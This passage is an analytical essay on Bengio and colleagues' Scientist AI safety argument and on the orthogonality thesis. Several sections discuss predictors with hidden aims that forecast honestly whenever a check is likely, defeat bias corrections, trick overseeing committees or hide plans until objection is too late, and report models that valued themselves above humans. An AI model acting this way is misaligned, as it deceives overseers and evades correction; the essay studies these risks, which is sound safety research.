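The argument for a small R applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm on a large scale, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In the 2025 talk, Bengio made a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good, the chance of playing 100 good moves at random is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

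The chatbot figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. A network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so one learned rule can cause many errors. If 1% of predictors had learned to treat any friendly reply as safe, and this rule caused all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous predictors would be 1%. Errors can be correlated in this way without any aim behind them. The AI weather models that forecast too few records made thousands of errors in the same direction because of how developers had trained them. Bengio and colleagues concede in an appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors align with changes to the predictor that hardly affect its loss.

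R would be hard to measure by experiment. Almost no network with random parameters predicts well, so researchers can't draw random networks and count the dangerous ones among those with a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove that claim.

### How much training could raise the share

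The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is a good answer to the worry that developers will reward steering, but it is less convincing about inductive bias, which could favour some networks over others with the same loss. If it favoured networks with a general planner and an aim, C could be enormous. Disagreement about inner optimisers therefore leads to disagreement about the size of C.

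Bengio and colleagues propose a useful check, which is to compare networks with similar losses and test whether the quantities that guide training, such as the slope of the loss, also predict which networks are dangerous. If they do, training could be more likely to produce the dangerous ones.

### Aims that never appear in words

The Explainer is meant to make it harder for the predictor to maintain hidden aims. It proposes statements that bear on a question, the predictor assigns each one a probability, and the answer follows from those probabilities. To give a false reassurance, the predictor would also have to assign false probabilities to the supporting statements and keep them consistent with its other answers. The predictor has no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next.

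Bengio and colleagues accept that this doesn't exclude an inner optimiser whose beliefs never appear in words. They reply that it would still have to make many coordinated errors, which the loss penalises. But the penalty may be tiny. If 10,000 of 10 billion answers are false, the error rate is one in a million, which hardly changes the average loss. The design requires training to give safety questions a minimum weight, which would increase the penalty, but Bengio and colleagues don't say how large that weight should be.

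### Harm as the posterior measures it

The definition of a dangerous predictor uses the posterior's probability of harm, which may differ from the true probability. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, but the data and prior support a probability of only 1%. A predictor that answers 1% matches the posterior exactly, so the bound doesn't account for its error.

The safety case therefore needs a neutral prior and data that nobody has selected to produce a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions. This resembles the universal prior, and Christiano argued that outside agents could manipulate that prior. Bengio and colleagues reply that if the posterior gave weight to the hypothesis of a malicious agent, it would also predict the harm that agent would do, making the guardrail more cautious. They add that the agent should appear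 in the predictor's explanations. But the false forecast in Christiano's argument could itself be an estimate of harm.

### Objections from critics

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on an earlier version of the proposal, raises two further objections. One is that an accurate answer can be dangerous. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the best plan might include building an AI agent to do the work. The current predictor outputs probabilities, so someone else would have to propose the plan, but the predictor might correctly give it a high probability of success. Bengio and colleagues rely on the guardrail to withhold such answers, and their safety argument doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor.

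The other objection is that a system can't learn what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replies that some of these assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor could learn from records of what any agent did and what followed, and that a separate program could choose new experiments, with a guardrail against harmful ones. This seems right but incomplete. In the hospital example, the results of a randomised trial would help the predictor even if someone else had run it. If the data contain no such trial, a well-calibrated predictor should assign an uncertain probability to the treatment working, which would make it less useful to a doctor who has to decide.

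At Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member asked whether a system that can predict agents is already capable of agency. Bengio agreed that a program could turn the predictor into an agent by querying it about what an agent would do to reach a goal. But the people who write the program decide whether it does this, and questions in the factual form don't have to be about anyone's actions.

### Planned experiments

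Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model on the converted data and measure whether deception falls as training continues. The second is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee wouldn't apply to it because the proof assumes training starts from random parameters. The existing model may also have picked up aims from ordinary text.

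It may be hard to tell whether the new training makes a model less capable. Bengio said that most open models his team tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system. If the experiments succeed, they will show that the method makes models more honest on the questions tested, but researchers will not have measured C and R unless they also look for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses.

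## What biased predictors imply for the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis may be true even if LawZero never builds a neutral predictor. People use the name for at least three claims. The existence claim is that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any final goal. The reuse claim is that a given predictor works for any goal, so an engineer only has to change the wrapper. The control claim is that an agent built with current methods will pursue the goal its developers put in the wrapper.

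### Who defends which claim

Bostrom defends the existence claim. In his footnote, he separates it from the control claim by noting that a logically possible combination may not be "practically easy" to build. He says we could predict a superintelligent agent's goal if its designers could engineer that goal, but he doesn't say they could.

Armstrong extends the thesis to agents that people could build, but he doesn't make the control claim either. He points out that designers might fail to give an AI the goal they intended, or succeed and then realise they had chosen the wrong one. For them, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

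In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that at least one agent is possible for each goal, and accepts that some agent designs suit only some goals. He also defends a strong form of the thesis, in which wanting something adds no difficulty beyond the difficulty of getting it. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could work out how to make a lot of them, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them.

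Yudkowsky's test helps us judge whether a predictor's bias counts against the orthogonality thesis. Suppose a predictor is bad at forecasting what happens when the sluice gate opens, because nobody has opened it for years. It would mislead the bird reserve, which wants a wet meadow, but it would mislead a farmer just as badly if someone paid him to flood his hay. The errors depend on the action and not on the final goal, so this bias doesn't refute even the strong form of the thesis.

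Few people explicitly defend the reuse claim, though the oracle argument relies on something like it. Armstrong attaches the same oracle to any goal, but he assumes the oracle is accurate, so he doesn't have to show that training would produce an accurate one.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, comes closest to the control claim. He says developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system excel at almost any reward function. The reward function then seems to determine the system's goal, at least if a goal is just a pattern in behaviour. But he describes game-playing systems that collected points by moving in circles, so a reward function may specify a goal its designers didn't intend. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* adds that very different motivations can produce behaviour that training rewards equally, which makes it hard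 to infer a system's motivation from its reward.

Some critics think defenders of the thesis switch between claims. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* accuses Bostrom and Armstrong of sliding from what is possible to what is likely, and partly blames the name, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko (2016) calls the thesis "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they rely on it. The existence claim is still useful, however, because it blocks the inference that an AI must be good because it is intelligent.

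### One predictor and every goal

*Predictors as Agents*, the 2019 essay about a predictor that watches an AI laboratory, ends by suggesting that its argument partly undermines the orthogonality thesis, because "an arbitrary predictor can't just be plugged into an arbitrary objective" and be expected to work well. The author later withdrew the argument about steering, but this conclusion still holds because uneven data alone can make a predictor worse for some goals.

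But that conclusion counts against the reuse claim, not the existence claim. Suppose there are two predictors and two goals:

| | Reserve's goal | Farmer's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on flood records | Works well | Works badly |
| Predictor trained on hay records | Works badly | Works well |

Neither predictor serves both goals, so the reuse claim is false of each. But each goal has a predictor that serves it, so both agents can exist. To refute the existence claim, someone would have to find a goal that every possible predictor serves badly. Dung similarly requires an opponent to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular final goals.

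Even the bank-run example, the clearest in-principle failure of neutrality, doesn't meet this standard. No accurate forecast suits both the regulator and the investor, but each of them could have a perfectly accurate predictor that suits their goal. Christiano's argument about the universal prior doesn't meet the standard either, because it doesn't show that every prior would have the same problem.

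### Incompleteness and convergence

Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligences that humans design. Under incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that none of them can have. Under convergence, every such superintelligence ends up with one of a few goals, a set smaller than the range of human motivations. Incompleteness alone would refute the thesis for these agents, but people often argue for convergence.

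Practical biases could support incompleteness. If nobody can safely collect data on some kind of action, we may be unable to train a predictor for goals that depend on that action. Armstrong also finds incompleteness more plausible than convergence, because a goal might be possible in theory but unreachable for human designers.

Biases give much less support to convergence. The orbit network's mistaken formulas varied from sample to sample, and hidden aims might vary between training runs too. Armstrong similarly argues that when designers fail to give an AI the goal they intended, accidents could just as well widen the range of goals as narrow it. Convergence would also have to occur even when people knew about it and were trying to prevent it, but those people could remove many biases with better data.

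### Training a new predictor for each goal

A defender of the thesis could accept that predictors are biased and train a different one for each goal. MuZero is an example, since its training fits the model to one game's score. If this method works for every goal, it is enough to support the existence claim. But the defender would have to give up the reuse claim, and each new goal would need its own training and perhaps its own data.

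Retraining fixes errors better than it fixes hidden aims. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 training runs produce a predictor with a hidden aim, and one produces a predictor without any. The existence claim is then true, because the agent that the designers want can exist. But if the other 999 predictors forecast honestly until deployment, the designers can't tell which one to use, and the control claim fails 99.9% of the time.

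### Correcting known biases

Another reply is to measure a predictor's bias and have the wrapper correct for it. Suppose the reserve wants the meadow to flood, and the chance of flooding is 50% if the gate is opened and 40% if it stays shut. If the predictor puts the first figure at 30%, the reserve will wrongly keep the gate shut. But if checks show that forecasts for opening are always 20 points too low, the wrapper can add 20 points, and the reserve will open the gate.

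The wrapper's correction works only while the predictor's error stays the same. A predictor that wanted the gate shut and expected the correction could report 10%, which the wrapper would raise to 30%. It could also report the same figure for every action, so that no correction could reveal which action was better.

The simplest way for a predictor with an aim to defeat the correction is to forecast honestly whenever a check is likely. The designers would then measure no bias and correct nothing, so a record of past errors may be of little use in judging such a predictor.

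Armstrong suggests surrounding a superintelligence with a large committee of human-level AIs that are dedicated to a goal G and check everything it does. He argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to believe the superintelligence would always trick the committee. He concedes that this argument fails for an AI far enough beyond human level to trick any such group.

Armstrong also describes a way to exploit an AI's aims. Suppose an AI would work towards G for a day in return for a large enough reward afterwards. Its operators could run a copy for a day, turn it off before giving it the reward, and start a new copy the next morning. Together the copies would pursue G, although none of them had G as a goal. He admits that tricks like this may not work, and a copy that realised it would not get the reward would have no reason to cooperate.

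### Agents without a trained predictor

The defender can also point to agents that don't need a trained predictor. A chess program that has the rules can use them equally well to search for moves that win or, if a programmer reverses the score, for moves that lose.

For more general agents, Yudkowsky cites mathematical designs that accept any utility function but need enormous computing power. Some of them can rewrite themselves without changing their goals. As of 2017, the computing time for the most advanced of these grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements being evaluated. Yudkowsky argues that a critic of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that researchers could make such designs efficient for some goals, such as protecting all sapient life, but not for others, such as making paperclips.

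These designs avoid the inner optimisers that might form when developers train a network. Some still don't avoid outside aims, because an agent like AIXI needs a prior, and the simulated inhabitants in Christiano's argument might also anticipate a correction. Even with a suitable prior, the design would support only the existence claim, since we can learn little from it about the networks that companies train.

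### Separation at a price

Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that developers can separate intelligence from goals, but usually have good reasons not to. He distinguishes orthogonality in design, where we can build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where one agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. His argument concerns only the runtime version, which is close to the reuse claim. When a commenter objected that the thesis is about design, Millidge agreed that he needed a better name and suggested "well factoredness".

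An agent that is fully orthogonal at runtime has a world model, a planner and a reward function, and engineers can replace any of them without changing the others. But planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation. Developers often train a network to produce good actions directly, which is faster but makes the network specific to one reward. They can save more computation by letting the network ignore whatever doesn't affect that reward.

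A model built for one goal can have much less to learn. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe the meadow. The farmer's goal depends on only three of them, and the other 17 don't affect those three. A model for the farmer has to distinguish only 2³, or 8, situations, while a model that could serve any goal would have to distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million. Real models exploit patterns instead of listing every situation, but the general model still has more to learn.

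*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values evolved together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. It concludes that assuming intelligence and values are completely separate is highly unrealistic. This is a reasonable objection to the reuse claim, but we can't tell which agents are possible from how intelligence evolved in animals.

A commenter on Millidge's essay suggests that large pretrained models fall in between, because they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data. That would include most goals people have had, but not necessarily the goal of counting the sand on Boracay.

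### The obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values converge. She expects agents to have some components that are neither pure beliefs nor pure values. She argues mainly against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, though she also has doubts about the existence claim.

One of her arguments is that different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choices. Suppose opening the gate is worth −40 to an agent if the river is high and 20 if it is low, and keeping it shut is worth 0 either way. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the river is high. A second agent puts the chance at 50%, but values the two outcomes at −16 and 32:

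    first agent:   0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 20 = 8
    second agent:  0.5 × (−16) + 0.5 × 32 = 8

Both agents open the gate. They would also agree about any other action if we rescaled the second agent's values in the same way, so we can't tell from their choices alone whether they differ in beliefs or values. Similarly, an agent with a biased predictor can act as if it had a different goal. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments. It is weaker still for a wrapper, because the predictor outputs its probabilities separately and we can check them against how often the river is high.

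Taylor's argument about concepts is a bigger problem for wrappers. As agents learn more, they describe the world in new terms, and someone has to translate their old goals into those terms. Suppose the reserve replaces a predictor that forecasts "wet" or "dry" with one that forecasts the amount of water in each layer of soil. The wrapper then needs a new rule for what counts as a wet meadow, and different rules may favour different actions. Taylor doubts that there is a satisfactory general way to translate goals, so a better predictor could force a change in the goal.

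She also argues that simple ways of separating beliefs from values tend to fail once an agent has enough computing power, because they produce subprocesses with aims of their own. Her examples include Solomonoff induction and oracles that make their own predictions come true. Most of these failures have happened only in thought experiments, but they are a good reason not to assume the most obvious design will work.

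### What an agent needs to know to serve many goals

There is also evidence that general agents must have knowledge that isn't specific to one goal. *General agents contain world models* (Jonathan Richens and colleagues, Google DeepMind) proves that if an agent is competent at enough goals, one can recover an approximate world model from its choices.

In this method, we give the agent pairs of goals and let it choose one from each. Suppose opening the gate floods the meadow 70% of the time. We ask the agent to open it 100 times and get either at most *k* floods or more than *k*, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A competent agent will choose "more than" if *k* is 60 and "at most" if *k* is 80. It will switch when *k* is about 70, so we can infer the probability even if the agent never reports one.

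If *p* is the true probability, the error in the recovered figure is at most:

    √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here *n* is the largest number of successive steps in a goal the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall short of the best possible. If *p* is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the limit is about 0.23 for 10-step goals and about 0.07 for 101-step goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or can't observe everything, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

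This result partly answers Taylor's argument about beliefs and values. An agent's choices under one unknown goal may fit many sets of beliefs, but competent choices under many known goals fit only a narrow range of probabilities. The result is also compatible with Millidge's argument, since an agent that serves only one goal can save effort by learning less. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even if we can't infer anything about the probabilities from its choices.

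The result also suggests a way to support the reuse claim, since an engineer could extract the model from a general agent and put it in a new wrapper. But the model may be inaccurate for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for the same 101-step agent is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. A wrapper that has to avoid rare disasters couldn't rely on such a model. An agent with a hidden aim might also make misleading choices if it recognised the questions used to extract the model, and the proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the agent chooses competently.

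An agent with a good model may still fail at some goals. In experiments with a simulated world of 20 states, researchers recovered models with low average errors from agents that failed completely at some goals.

### Whether intelligence brings good values

The experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that a predictor's dispositions depend on its training data, since models of the same size made very different choices after being trained on different stories about AI. More intelligent predictors may therefore not acquire better dispositions. Developers may be able to produce good behaviour by choosing the training data, but others could use the same method to produce bad behaviour.

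*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for values in 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest models' preferences were circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) in less than 1% of the sampled cases. The preferences of more capable models were also more alike, but this is weak evidence that capable systems converge on good values, because these models learned from similar text and had similar further training, and some of their values were bad. In some cases, models valued themselves above humans.

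A predictor that learns from human text should also become good at moral reasoning, because people write a lot about right and wrong. Dung discusses the objection that moral and general abilities develop together, so a superintelligence would probably have both. He replies that an agent can know what people ought to do without caring about it. A wrapper might use an accurate forecast of people's moral objections to choose a plan that avoids them, or to hide the plan until it is too late to object.

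A bias towards familiar human goals wouldn't guarantee good values either. Armstrong's examples of human motivation include saints and serial killers, and the records that help a predictor plan a rescue may also help it plan a robbery.

Some opponents of the thesis don't expect intelligence to bring good values. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts the existence claim but argues that "intelligence is not a neutral engine". It predicts that competition will favour agents that value intelligence itself, because an agent devoted to paperclips has to keep translating that goal as its concepts change. A commenter objects that ants are very successful without much intelligence, and that many simple, fast-copying agents might outcompete a few clever ones. The essay doesn't predict that the winners will share human morality. Taylor also denies that her thesis implies superintelligences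 will be good, and Wei Dai replied that alignment is as important as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values.

Incompleteness could make good values harder to achieve. Yudkowsky reports that Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals would remain stable in powerful AIs that reflect on themselves. These might be goals about an AI's own sensory data, since developers can check those more easily during training. The stable goals might then exclude the ones that are good for people.
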